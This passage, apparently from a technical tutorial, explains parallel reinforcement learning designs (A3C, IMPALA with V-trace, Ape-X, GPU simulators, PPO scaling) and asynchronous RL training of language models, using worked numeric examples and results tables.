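That ratio compares a cluster with a single GPU, so it doesn't show how much each added worker contributed. *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Gorila's speed-ups as significant but sub-linear, and reports that Gorila used experience less efficiently than single-threaded DQN. By the measures in the table above, Gorila reduced elapsed time and increased total experience.

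### A3C

A year later, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got better average results from one machine with 16 processor cores and no GPU. Their best method was asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. The machine's memory holds one shared policy and one shared critic. There is no separate learner, because each of the 16 workers computes its own updates by repeating these steps:

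1. Copy the shared parameters.
2. Take up to five actions with the copied policy, stopping early if the game ends.
3. Set R to 0 if the game has ended. Otherwise, set it to the critic's value for the state reached.
4. Go back through the actions from last to first. At each one, replace R with r + γR, where r is the reward for that action. Then compute the advantage, R − V(s), which is how much better things went than the critic expected. Add ∇ log π(a | s) × (R − V(s)) to the policy's gradient, and add a term to the critic's gradient that moves V(s) towards R.
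5. Apply both gradients to the shared parameters immediately, without waiting for the other workers, and return to step 1.

Suppose the critic values every cell of the corridor at 0.5 and a worker walks from cell 1 to the dock. Calculated backwards from the dock, R is 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the advantages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.31, and all three steps towards the dock become more likely. Q-learning needed three episodes before the reward affected the update at cell 1, while here it takes one episode.

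Workers update the parameters without locking them, so one may overwrite part of another's update. Collecting gradients over five actions makes this rarer. A worker's gradient may also be slightly stale by the time it arrives. Mnih and colleagues also added a small bonus for keeping the policy random, which discouraged it from settling too early on a poor strategy.

A3C has no replay memory. Its 16 workers are usually in different parts of the game, so successive updates draw on different scenes, and this variety was enough to keep training stable. Leaving out the replay memory also made it possible to use on-policy methods. Mnih and colleagues also built parallel versions of Q-learning in which workers explored at different rates. Some ended up taking a random action half the time, others 10 per cent or 1 per cent of the time.

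A3C's drawback is that it discards each step after using it once. Mnih and colleagues thought adding replay could make their methods much more data-efficient, especially where acting in the environment takes longer than updating the network.

They report scores for 57 Atari games on a scale where random play earns 0 per cent and a professional human tester 100 per cent:

| Method | Training | Mean | Median |
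|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, GPU | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 4 days, 100 machines | 215.2% | 71.3% |
| Prioritised DQN | 8 days, GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 CPU cores | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 496.8% | 116.6% |
| A3C with a recurrent network | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

A3C had the highest mean, but prioritised DQN, which replays the most informative steps more often, kept the highest median. A few games with enormous scores pull the mean up. In Atlantis, A3C's four-day score is about 6,800 per cent when normalised with the human and random scores that Nair and colleagues published. That one game contributes about 120 of the 497 points in the mean.

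To measure the effect of adding workers, Mnih and colleagues divided the time one worker took to reach a fixed score by the time several workers took, and averaged the result over seven games:

| Workers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| Q-learning, several steps at a time | 2.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Q-learning, one step at a time | 3.0 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 24.1 |

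This comparison is cleaner than Gorila's because the method and the machine stay the same. With 16 workers, A3C reached 78 per cent of a perfect 16-fold speed-up. One-step Q-learning finished 24 times as fast as with one worker, which faster data collection alone can't explain. Sixteen workers gather experience at most 16 times as fast as one, so they must have needed about a third less experience in total. Mnih and colleagues found that one-step methods often needed less data with more workers, and they suspect that the extra workers reduce a bias in those methods.

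### The critical batch size

Once an update is accurate enough, making it more accurate achieves little. Let g be the true gradient, and suppose the learner takes a step of size η along the average of N estimates. The expected return rises by about η|g|², but because the slope changes along the way, the learner loses about ½Lη²(|g|² + σ²/N), where L measures the curvature. With the best choice of η, the progress per update is

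|g|²/(2L) × N/(N + B), where B = σ²/|g|²

B is called the critical batch size. With a batch of size N, the learner makes N/(N + B) of the progress that a noise-free gradient would allow. When N is far below B, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. When N equals B, the learner makes half the possible progress, so even an infinite batch could only double it.

For the corridor robot at p = 0.5, B is about 1.1. Ten runs per update give 90 per cent of the possible progress, so another 990 add less than 10 percentage points. When the robot heads for the dock with probability 0.9, B is about 26. Ten runs now give 28 per cent, 100 give 79 per cent and 1,000 give 97 per cent. Large batches have become more useful because the gradient has shrunk much faster than the noise.

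A learner can estimate B during training from the gradients it receives. The spread between workers gives σ², and their average gives g after a correction for the remaining noise. If the workers' gradients nearly agree, adding more workers to the batch gains little.

### The slowest worker

If the learner waits for every worker, the slowest one determines how long each round takes. In the earlier example, 100 workers each took 100 ms per trajectory. If one trajectory in a hundred, at random, takes 500 ms instead, the average time per trajectory rises only to 104 ms. With 100 workers, however, the chance that at least one is slow in a given round is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The average round then takes 374 ms including synchronisation, and the speed-up falls from 83 to 28.

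When the delays come from some games lasting longer than others, the learner can ask each worker for a fixed number of steps instead of a complete game. It can also stop waiting for slow workers, as Gorila and A3C do, and accept some outdated gradients. Liu and colleagues warn that these can have a large effect on stability and convergence. Gorila's parameter server discarded any gradient older than a set limit, which wasted work that slow machines had already done.

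### Duplicated exploration

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player needs a long series of correct moves to score at all, and adding workers barely helped. Starting from positions taken from human play, DQN scored 50, Gorila scored 84 with a hundred workers, and A3C scored 67, while the human professional scored 4,182.

If the first reward requires 20 correct moves in a row and the policy chooses between two moves at random, about one run in a million succeeds. A thousand workers with that policy would need about a thousand rounds to see a single reward. Until then, every return is zero, so each worker's estimated policy gradient is zero, and averaging over more workers still gives zero.

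*Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) uses an example in which several workers start at the same point and each chooses one of several chains to explore. With ten workers and ten chains, if all the workers start with the same beliefs and pick whichever chain looks best, they all explore the same one. If each picks at random, they cover 6.5 chains on average. To cover all ten, they need some way to divide up the chains.

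In 2015, Mannion and Howley gave each worker a different part of the state-action space and used the results to initialise a master's value estimates. Grounds and Kudenko had decided against dividing the space, accepting some duplicated effort so that all their workers could concentrate on the states a good policy was likely to visit.

### K-Myriad: different policies for different workers

K-Myriad trains a set of policies to spread out before they have a task to learn. It rewards them for the entropy of the states they visit as a group, which measures how evenly their visits are spread across the states. In the corridor, robots that all stayed in cell 3 would have an entropy of zero, and robots that divided their time equally among the three cells would have the maximum.

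A continuous state space has no cells to count, so K-Myriad measures the distance from each visited state to its fifth-nearest neighbour among all the visited states. Large distances mean the states are well spread. The neighbour may come from another policy's run, so a policy gains little by going where the others have already been. The policies share most of one neural network to save memory, and each has its own small set of output layers.

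De Paola and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated copies of a four-legged robot, controlled by 1, 10 or 50 policies. On open ground, the single policy achieved the highest entropy. Among pyramids and in caves, where the robot also had to climb or descend, 50 policies did better. In all four environments, the 50 policies differed more from one another than the 10 policies did.

The noise calculation explains the single policy's advantage on open ground. It learned from 1,000 trajectories per update, while each of the 50 policies learned from only 20. If the trajectories are equally noisy, the gradient for each policy's own output layers has 50 times the variance of the single policy's. De Paola and colleagues also attribute the slower learning to the smaller batches, and the gap narrowed with longer training.

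They then gave the robot a task, with a reward of 1 for coming within a metre of a goal and 0 otherwise. They tested all 50 policies, kept the one that succeeded most often, and trained it further with PPO on 300 copies of the robot. This policy learned faster at first than one that had explored alone, but the two ended at about the same level. Both clearly beat PPO from a random start.

The head start took 120 million simulated steps of exploration, 12 times as many as the 10 million in the PPO run that followed, so it makes most sense when several tasks can reuse the same set of policies. It may also be worthwhile when ordinary training can't find the reward. PPO from a random start learned to reach goals within 4.5 metres, but still did poorly on more distant ones after extended training.

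## Choosing how workers and learner exchange data

A worker can send the learner a gradient, a whole trajectory, or single steps for a replay memory. It can also share a processor with the learner and send nothing. The choice affects who has to wait for whom, and how old the data is when the learner uses it.

The choice also affects how much data must be sent. A gradient's size doesn't depend on how much experience went into it, while a trajectory grows with every step. For a network with 1.6 million parameters, a gradient of 32-bit numbers takes 6.4 MB. A walking robot that records 50 sensor readings per step would need 32,000 steps to produce that much data, so sending trajectories uses less bandwidth. A robot that records uncompressed 256 × 256 colour images produces as much in 33 frames, which favours sending gradients, as A3C and Gorila did.

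### Synchronous collection

The simplest design is synchronous. Batched advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, keeps a single copy of the policy. At each step, the workers send in their latest observations, the policy chooses all their actions in one pass, and every environment must finish the step before any can start the next. After a few steps, the learner updates the policy from the whole batch. The data is never stale, and a GPU can process large batches efficiently.

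A2C works well when the environments need little computation and take about the same time to run, as Atari games do. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) tested A2C on a 3D puzzle task with episodes of varying length and slow restarts. On 48 CPUs, it processed 5,000 frames per second when the workers waited for one another after every step, and 17,500 when they waited only at the end of each stretch of steps.

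Waiting less often helps because the delays average out. Suppose a step usually takes 1 ms, but one step in a hundred takes 11 ms. With 48 workers, if the learner waits for all of them after every step, a step takes 4.8 ms on average. If it waits only after every 20 steps, the average falls to 1.8 ms, because few workers have more than one or two slow steps in 20.

PPO usually follows the same pattern. Each worker runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, then all workers stop while the learner updates the policy. The learner goes through the data several times in small pieces called minibatches, discards it, and sends the new policy to the workers.

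A central learner can become a bottleneck when the network is large and every simulator needs a GPU. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) removes the central learner. Each worker has its own GPU, simulators and copy of the network. The workers compute gradients from their own experience and average them directly with one another. They all start from the same network and apply the same averaged gradient, so their copies stay identical.

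Wijmans and colleagues used DD-PPO to train virtual robots to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. The scanned buildings ranged from 135 MB to 8 GB, and the large ones took much longer to simulate. Once 60 per cent of the workers have finished collecting, DD-PPO cuts the others short, as long as they have completed at least a quarter of their steps. With buildings of similar complexity, 256 GPUs gathered experience 196 times as fast as one. With the full mixture, the system scaled poorly if it waited for every worker, but almost as well if it cut the slow ones short. Cutting workers short means large buildings contribute less data, but they found no loss in performance. In under three days, 64 GPUs gathered 2.5 billion steps, and the trained robot failed in about one validation episode in a thousand.

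### Why stale data biases an update

An asynchronous design lets the workers carry on while the learner updates, so their data may be stale when it arrives.

The policy gradient is an average over the actions that the current policy would choose. In stale data, each action appears as often as the old policy chose it. Suppose two actions, A and B, both earn a reward of 1. The policy chose A with probability 0.6 when the worker collected the data, and now chooses it with probability 0.3. Neither action is better, so the true gradient is zero. If the policy has one parameter, like the corridor robot's, each A in the data adds 0.7 to the gradient and each B subtracts 0.3:

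- At the current frequencies: 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0
- At the old frequencies: 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3

The stale update pushes the policy back towards its old behaviour. This bias doesn't average out with more data from the old policy. An accurate baseline would remove it here, where the rewards are equal, but not in general.

Critics have a similar problem. A critic trained on old coin-flipping runs in the corridor would still value cell 2 at 0.38 after the policy had learned to head straight for the dock, even though the cell would then be worth 0.9.

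### The importance weight

The learner can correct for this by reweighting the old data, as in the corridor. Let μ(a | s) be the probability that the worker's old policy gave to an action, and π(a | s) the probability under the current policy. For any quantity f(a), multiplying and dividing by μ gives

Σ π(a | s) f(a) = Σ μ(a | s) × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × f(a)

The left side is the average the learner needs to estimate. The right side is an average over the data it has, with each sample multiplied by π/μ, the importance weight. The method works only if the old policy had some chance of choosing every action the current policy might choose.

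Action A's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.3, so its weight is 0.5. Action B's rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so its weight is 1.75. The weighted gradient is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.3 = 0, which is the correct value.

In another state, an action's probability might rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Its weight would then be 3, and ten such actions in a row would have a combined weight of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If only one other action were available at each step, the combined weight over ten steps would average 1 but have a variance of about 22,000. The estimate would be unbiased but far too noisy to use.

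The weights also measure staleness better than a count of versions does, because ten small updates may change a policy less than a single large update. *Stale but Stable* (2026) makes the same point about language models.

### IMPALA: sending trajectories to a central learner

IMPALA, a system from DeepMind, handles stale data by capping the importance weights. At the start of each trajectory, a worker fetches the latest policy and runs it for a fixed number of steps. It then queues the trajectory for the learner, along with the action probabilities μ that the learner needs to compute the weights, and starts again without waiting for the learner to update the policy. The design suits a cluster with hundreds of CPUs for simulation and one or a few GPUs for learning.

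The learner corrects the data with a method called V-trace. It uses two versions of the importance weight, each with an upper limit:

ρₜ = min(ρ̄, π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ))

cₜ = min(c̄, π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ))

With both limits set to 1, a weight of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and a weight of 3 becomes 1. Working backwards from the end of the trajectory, the learner then computes a target vₜ for the critic's value of each state:

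vₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] + γcₜ [vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ₊₁)]

The first bracket is the difference between what happened at this step and what the critic predicted. The second carries back these differences from later steps. If the data is fresh, all the weights are 1 and the target is the same return that A3C computes.

Suppose the critic again values every cell of the corridor at 0.5, and a worker walks from cell 1 to the dock. With fresh data, the targets for cells 3, 2 and 1 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If the old policy stepped towards the dock with probability 0.6 and the current one does so with probability 0.3, every weight is 0.5 and the targets are 0.75, 0.59 and 0.51. These targets are closer to 0.5 because the walk is weaker evidence about the current policy, which would seldom make it.

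For the policy, the learner multiplies the usual gradient by ρₜ:

ρₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) [rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ)]

This corrects for how often the old policy chose each action in a state, but not for how often it reached that state.

### What truncation costs

Cutting a weight from 3 to 1 brings back some of the bias that the weight was there to remove. Suppose the action whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.9 ends the run with a reward of 1, and the only alternative ends it with 0. The state is worth 0.9 under the current policy. Espeholt and colleagues show that the critic instead learns the value of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to min(ρ̄μ, π). With ρ̄ = 1, that policy takes the rewarded action with probability

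min(0.3, 0.9) / [min(0.3, 0.9) + min(0.7, 0.1)] = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

So the critic settles on 0.75. It would settle on 0.3 with no correction at all. The bias disappears as the two policies converge.

In return, no sample gets a weight above 1. A product of weights capped at 1 lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, compared with about 22,000 for the product of the ten uncapped weights. The limit ρ̄ determines which value the critic settles on, while c̄ affects only how fast it gets there. Espeholt and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄, and 1 worked best.

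They also trained IMPALA with and without V-trace on five 3D tasks. In a game of laser tag, the average return was 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 without it. When they drew half of each batch from a replay buffer, which made the data much staler, scores rose on all five tasks with V-trace and fell on all five without it.

PPO uses the importance weight in a different way. For an action with weight w and advantage A, it maximises

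min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" limits w to the given range and ε is often 0.2. Once a good action's weight passes 1.2, this expression stops growing, so the gradient for that sample is zero. That prevents the policy from moving too far during several passes over one batch. But if the data is already stale when it arrives, many samples may be outside the range from the start. A good action with a weight of 3 teaches PPO nothing, whereas V-trace still learns from it with a weight of 1. *AcceRL* (2026), which trains robot models asynchronously, replaces PPO's hard cut-off for this reason and recomputes the critic's values with the current network. *Align and Filter* (2026) uses V-trace to recompute the advantages once, for the policy at the start of an update, before optimising.

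### IMPALA's speed and scores

With 500 CPUs and one GPU, IMPALA processed 250,000 frames per second. A distributed version of A3C processed 46,000 to 50,000 on 200 CPUs, about half as many per CPU. On a set of 30 tasks learned together, IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach a score that A3C approached after seven and a half days. IMPALA's final score was 49.4 per cent of human performance when its settings were adjusted during training and 46.5 per cent when they were not. A3C scored 23.8 per cent.

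This design is limited when the learner can't keep up with its workers. With a deeper network, IMPALA could process only 30,000 frames per second on one GPU and needed eight GPUs to reach 210,000. Data can also become staler while it waits in the queue. If workers produce 12,000 steps per second and the learner uses 10,000, the queue grows by 120,000 steps in a minute, and each new trajectory then waits 12 seconds. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), which studies language models, separates this waiting from the staleness that builds up while a trajectory is still in progress. Adding workers makes the queue grow faster, so a team should first limit the queue's length or speed up the learner.

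### Ape-X: filling a shared replay memory

Off-policy methods can use much older data. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, in which workers add single steps to one large replay memory and a learner draws batches from it. The workers and the learner don't wait for each other. Experience goes out of date more slowly than gradients do, so Ape-X can send it in large, infrequent batches. Horgan and colleagues say that the workers and the learner could be in different data centres.

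As in prioritised DQN, the learner draws steps with a large error more often. The error is the gap between the network's estimate and the target computed from what happened. In the Atari experiments, the chance of drawing a step was proportional to its error to the power 0.6, so the learner drew a step with ten times the error about four times as often. Earlier versions of prioritised replay gave every new step the highest priority until the learner had trained on it. With hundreds of workers, that would fill the batches with the newest data, so in Ape-X each worker estimates a step's error before sending it.

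For Atari, Ape-X used 360 workers with one CPU core each. Together they produced about 12,500 steps per second, while the learner's GPU processed about 9,700. The learner therefore used each step less than once on average, and the priorities determined which steps it used. The memory held about two million steps, which the workers took 160 seconds to produce. The learner made about 3,000 updates in that time, so the oldest data was thousands of versions behind. Q-learning tolerates old data because it is off-policy. Ape-X is slightly less tolerant because it adds up the rewards from three successive steps without correcting for the old policy, but it still learned well.

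After five days, Ape-X's median score over 57 Atari games was 358 per cent of human level from the human starting positions, against 117 per cent for A3C. Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames per game, 114 times as many as Rainbow, a strong single-GPU method that reached 153 per cent with 200 million.

Scores rose as Horgan and colleagues increased the number of workers from 8 to 256, although the number of updates stayed the same. More workers also replace the contents of the memory faster, so the improvement might have come from fresher data. To check, they ran 32 workers and stored each step eight times, which made the data as fresh as with 256 workers. Scores were still lower than with 256 real workers, so the variety of the experience mattered too. Ape-X suits off-policy methods and simulators that take little compute, but Horgan and colleagues say it isn't directly applicable where data is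 hard to obtain.

### Simulation and learning on one GPU

All these designs move data between processors. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) instead runs the physics and the neural network on the same GPU. Thousands of simulated robots are rows in one large array, which the network reads directly from GPU memory. All the robots advance one step together, as in A2C. Makoviychuk and colleagues report training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with a CPU simulator and a GPU learner.

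Newer systems work on the same principle. *Isaac Lab* (2025) succeeds Isaac Gym and adds cameras and other sensors. *mjlab* (2026) uses a GPU version of the MuJoCo simulator. It records the GPU operations in one simulation step and replays them, so the CPU doesn't have to issue each one again. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* presents Newton 1.0, an open-source physics engine announced in 2026 that works with Isaac Lab.

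With eight GPUs and 16,384 environments, *Isaac Lab* reports more than 1.6 million steps per second for a robot arm opening a drawer, and more than 900,000 for a robot hand and arm lifting an object. Both figures include learning time. Simulation alone can be far faster. *FALCON-S* (2026), a simulator for low-flying aircraft, reaches 19.5 million steps per second with 16,384 environments. At that speed, simulating 150 million steps takes about 8 seconds, but a PPO run of that length takes a few minutes, so even an infinitely fast simulator would shorten training by less than a tenth.

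In tasks with complicated physics, the simulator limits training speed more than the learner does. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, ran at nearly the same speed with and without PPO updates on most of its heavier tasks, so a faster learner wouldn't have helped there. Timing both parts before buying hardware shows which one to speed up.

Adding environments eventually stops increasing speed, too. *FALCON-S* peaked at 73.6 million steps per second with about 262,000 environments and fell to 67.1 million steps per second with about a million environments. Which simulator is faster can also depend on the number of environments. In tests on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) was about 37 per cent faster than mjlab with 1,024 environments but slightly slower with 8,192.

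GPU simulation has other limits:

- **Memory.** *Isaac Lab*'s most realistic cameras ran out of memory beyond 48 environments. A method that renders many small images together scales to thousands.
- **Contacts.** *MuJoCoUni* (2026) lists fixed buffers and approximate solvers among the compromises of GPU physics. *LocoMuJoCo* found a default setting for the G1 with room for only 8 contacts, which the robot fills just by standing, and raised it to 16.
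- **Leftover CPU work.** Parts of *Isaac Lab* still depend on the speed of a single CPU core. A desktop computer with one GPU and a fast CPU came close to a server with two GPUs on the drawer task.

Simulation doesn't always have to run on the GPU. *UniLab* (2026) simulated on CPUs and learned on a GPU, and finished a PPO task in about 109 minutes, compared with 111 to 120 minutes for an all-GPU system.

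### PPO or replay in large simulations

PPO is still the most common choice for this kind of training. *QTOP* (2026) attributes this to its stability, scalability and well-optimised software. A fast simulator produces new data quickly, so discarding data after one update matters little. It matters much more on a physical robot, where data is harder to collect, and *Physical AI* (2026) recommends off-policy methods there.

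Off-policy methods have recently become competitive in simulation as well. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) calls scaling them to massively parallel simulation "surprisingly difficult", and a 2024 adaptation still performed worse than PPO at walking. *FastTD3* (2025) got good results on humanoid robots by combining parallel simulation with large batches and a replay memory. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) extended this to robots with all their joints active and added FastSAC, a version of soft actor-critic. On a single consumer GPU, both methods trained robots to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes while the simulator pushed the robots and varied their mass and friction. PPO learned more slowly and struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds. FastSAC policies trained to imitate human movements also worked on physical G1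 robots.

Seo and colleagues found that simulation often became the bottleneck on uneven ground. When it does, training several times on each step makes better use of the GPU than waiting for new data. *FlashRFCL* (2026) cites several other studies in which off-policy methods matched or beat PPO's final performance in less time. PPO is a sensible first choice for a simple, fast simulator, and replay is worth trying when the simulator is slow or the policy will keep learning on a real robot.

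### When results change with the number of environments

The number of environments affects what PPO learns as well as how fast it learns. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating each round of collection and updating as one large step. If the step is too large and based on too little data, the policy jumps around a good solution without reaching it. More environments reduce the noise in each step. They also tend to make the step smaller relative to the amount of data, because PPO keeps the policy close to the one that collected the whole batch.

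When a team adds environments, Beukman and colleagues recommend splitting the extra data into more minibatches while keeping the minibatch size and learning rate the same. An earlier study had used minibatches of 98,304 steps on a set of difficult robot tasks with up to 24,576 environments. Returning to the default of 16,384 steps greatly improved PPO and narrowed its gap to a more complex method.

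Beukman and colleagues also tested the idea on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated 2D physics puzzles. The policy stopped improving before 10 billion steps in the standard set-up of about 2,000 environments, but kept improving up to a trillion steps with more than a million environments on 128 GPUs. These results are for tasks with frequent rewards. They leave open whether the results hold when rewards are rare. A team with less hardware can imitate more environments by collecting several rounds of data before each update, but training then takes longer.

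Adding robots can also help less when they all start their episodes at the same moment, because they then stay at about the same point in the task. With episodes of 1,000 steps and updates every 20, each batch covers only 2 per cent of an episode, however many robots there are. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts them at different times. On two robot tasks, ordinary PPO gained less and less from extra environments, while the staggered version kept getting faster beyond 6,000 environments.

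### Finding the cause of a problem

The learner can log the importance weights to help locate faults. If a worker and the learner have the same version of the policy, every weight should be 1 before the update begins. Any other value points to a bug or a difference in how the two machines calculate probabilities.

It can also log the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.33 if one has a probability of 0.9. Entropy normally falls as a policy improves, so a fall is a warning sign mainly when returns have stopped rising.

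| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Idle learner | Simulation is too slow, or the learner is waiting for the slowest worker | Add workers, cut slow ones short, or reuse data with an off-policy method |
| Idle workers | Updates take longer than simulation, or workers are waiting for one another | Add learner GPUs, synchronise less often, or use fewer workers |
| Rising importance weights | A growing queue, workers that rarely fetch the new policy, or updates that are too large | Shorten the queue, fetch the policy more often, or reduce the step size |
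| Falling policy entropy while returns are flat | The policy has settled too early on a poor strategy | Increase the bonus for randomness, or give workers different exploration rates |
| Results that change with the number of workers | A different amount of data per update, a different minibatch size, more staleness, or episodes that all start together | Keep the minibatch size and learning rate fixed, check the staleness, and stagger the starts |

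## Parallel training of large language models

Reinforcement learning on a language model has the same parts as in the corridor example. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a Markov decision process. The policy is the model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward comes only at the end, for example if a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The discount factor γ is 1, so a long correct answer earns as much as a short one. A trajectory is one complete response, or a whole session if the model uses tools such as a search engine. The workers are the machines that generate text, and the learner is the group of machines that updates the model's weights.

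Many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. The workers generate several responses to each question, and the learner computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, often divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and the others 0, and 4 of 16 are correct, the advantages before that division are 0.75 for the correct responses and −0.25 for the others. One response's reward therefore changes another's advantage, but no response affects another's text or reward, so the problem is uncoupled and this is parallel reinforcement learning.

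### Why generation takes so long

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token needs a pass through the whole network. The learner has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens of a response together. Most teams therefore give generation most of their hardware. Fu and colleagues used three-quarters of their GPUs for it, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 of 80 in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. But Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) used more GPUs for training than for generation in *PipelineRL*, with 80 for training and 48 for generation.

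A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token, and this takes about as long for one response as for fifty, so the GPU is efficient only when it generates many responses at once. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, Piché and colleagues found that output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to about 128. Spreading a fixed batch over twice as many GPUs saves little time, because each GPU then generates half as many responses at once.

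Long responses increase idle time in synchronous training. A presentation of AReaL by Fu, Gao and colleagues gives the example of a batch in which most responses take 10 minutes and one takes 2 hours. Suppose 16 machines write one response each. They do 15 × 10 + 120 = 270 minutes of work, but a synchronous learner occupies all 16 for 120 minutes, or 1,920 machine-minutes, so they are idle 86 per cent of the time. If each machine instead starts a new response as soon as it finishes one, and one response in 16 still takes 2 hours, the average response takes 17 minutes. The machines then finish 16 responses about every 17 minutes, seven times as fast. Real speed-ups are closer to two or three times, partly because the learner needs time too.

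DD-PPO dealt with slow robot simulations by cutting them short. This works less well for language models, because an unfinished proof has no answer to mark. Khatri and colleagues limit length by inserting an instruction to stop thinking and answer after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens. Some responses still reach the token limit before finishing, and the researchers found that training usually became unstable once 10 to 15 per cent did.

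### Generating with slightly old weights

An asynchronous system keeps the workers writing while the learner trains. In AReaL, this works as follows:

1. Each worker writes many responses at once and starts a new one whenever one ends.
2. A separate service marks each finished response and stores it in a buffer with its reward.
3. As soon as the buffer holds a full batch, the learner updates the model with it. It uses each response only once.
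4. The workers pause, load the new weights and continue their unfinished responses.

A single response can therefore begin with version 10 of the model and end with version 12. The workers also store calculations for the earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, which were made with the old weights. AReaL recalculates them after each update. PipelineRL, which also changes the weights mid-response, keeps the old ones to save time, and Piché and colleagues found that this made the output differ only slightly more from the current model's. In a test on four nodes, changing weights mid-response raised AReaL's generation speed by 12 to 17 per cent, so most of its overall speed-up probably comes from running generation and training at the same time.

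The design needs extra memory because the workers keep their own copy of the weights while the learner updates the original. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts the worst case at about double the memory for parameters, though the copy can be stored in a compressed format.

AReaL limits staleness by controlling when workers may start new responses. If N is the number of responses requested so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the current version of the model and η is the maximum staleness, a request may go ahead only if

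⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

The brackets mean rounding down. With B = 512, i = 10 and η = 4, the workers can start up to 7,680 responses in total. The learner has already used 5,120 of them, so at most 2,560 (five batches) can be in progress or waiting. At η = 0 the limit is one batch, and the system is synchronous again.

Khatri and colleagues instead limit the learner, which waits if it gets a set number of updates ahead of the workers. A third option, used in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, is to discard old responses before training. The method gives full weight to the time a response spent waiting, but scales the staleness that built up while it was being written by how far the model has since drifted on the earlier part of the text.

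A strict age limit would discard mostly long responses, because they take longest to write and are usually the stalest. These may be the answers to the hardest questions. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests its rule for weighting stale data in a simulated system where longer responses arrive later. The rule gave better results than the usual GRPO-style methods.

### How much staleness a model can tolerate

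PPO's limit on importance weights can keep stale samples from contributing to the update. Suppose a good token had probability 0.2 when a worker generated it, 0.6 just before the current update, and 0.66 partway through. Its weight is 0.66/0.2 = 3.3, above the usual limit of 1.2. Fu and colleagues instead apply the limit only to the change since the start of the update, which is 0.66/0.6 = 1.1, so the token still contributes. They correct for the earlier change separately, by multiplying by 0.6/0.2 = 3.

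They tested both versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a maths competition:

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | Modified PPO | Tokens trained on per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | 42.0 | 129,000 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 269,000 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 357,000 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 357,000 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 372,000 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 382,000 |
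| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 397,000 |

The modified version's score drops by at most one point up to a staleness of 8. Fu and colleagues recommend a large limit for speed, but in this test a limit of 2 gave nearly all the speedup. The score of 23.3 doesn't fit the scores around it, so something may have gone wrong in that run.

In full training runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AReaL took 14.8 hours and a synchronous version of it took 41.0 hours, which gives the headline speed-up of 2.77 times. veRL, a separate synchronous system, took 33.6 hours, so AReaL was 2.3 times as fast. With 32 billion parameters, AReaL was 1.6 times as fast as its own synchronous version and 1.5 times as fast as veRL. Its final scores were within 1.5 points of the synchronous scores at every model size for which Fu and colleagues had both.

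Piché and colleagues compared PipelineRL with the common practice of generating a large batch and making many updates from it. On 128 GPUs, PipelineRL reached the same rewards about twice as fast as a baseline with 32 updates per batch, although they estimated part of the baseline's speed from smaller measurements. The baseline diverged with 64 updates per batch.

Some of PipelineRL's tokens were more than 50,000 responses old, or about 50 updates, which sounds worse than the baseline. But only the early tokens of long responses are that old. A better measure is the effective sample size, the share of fresh data that would be equally informative:

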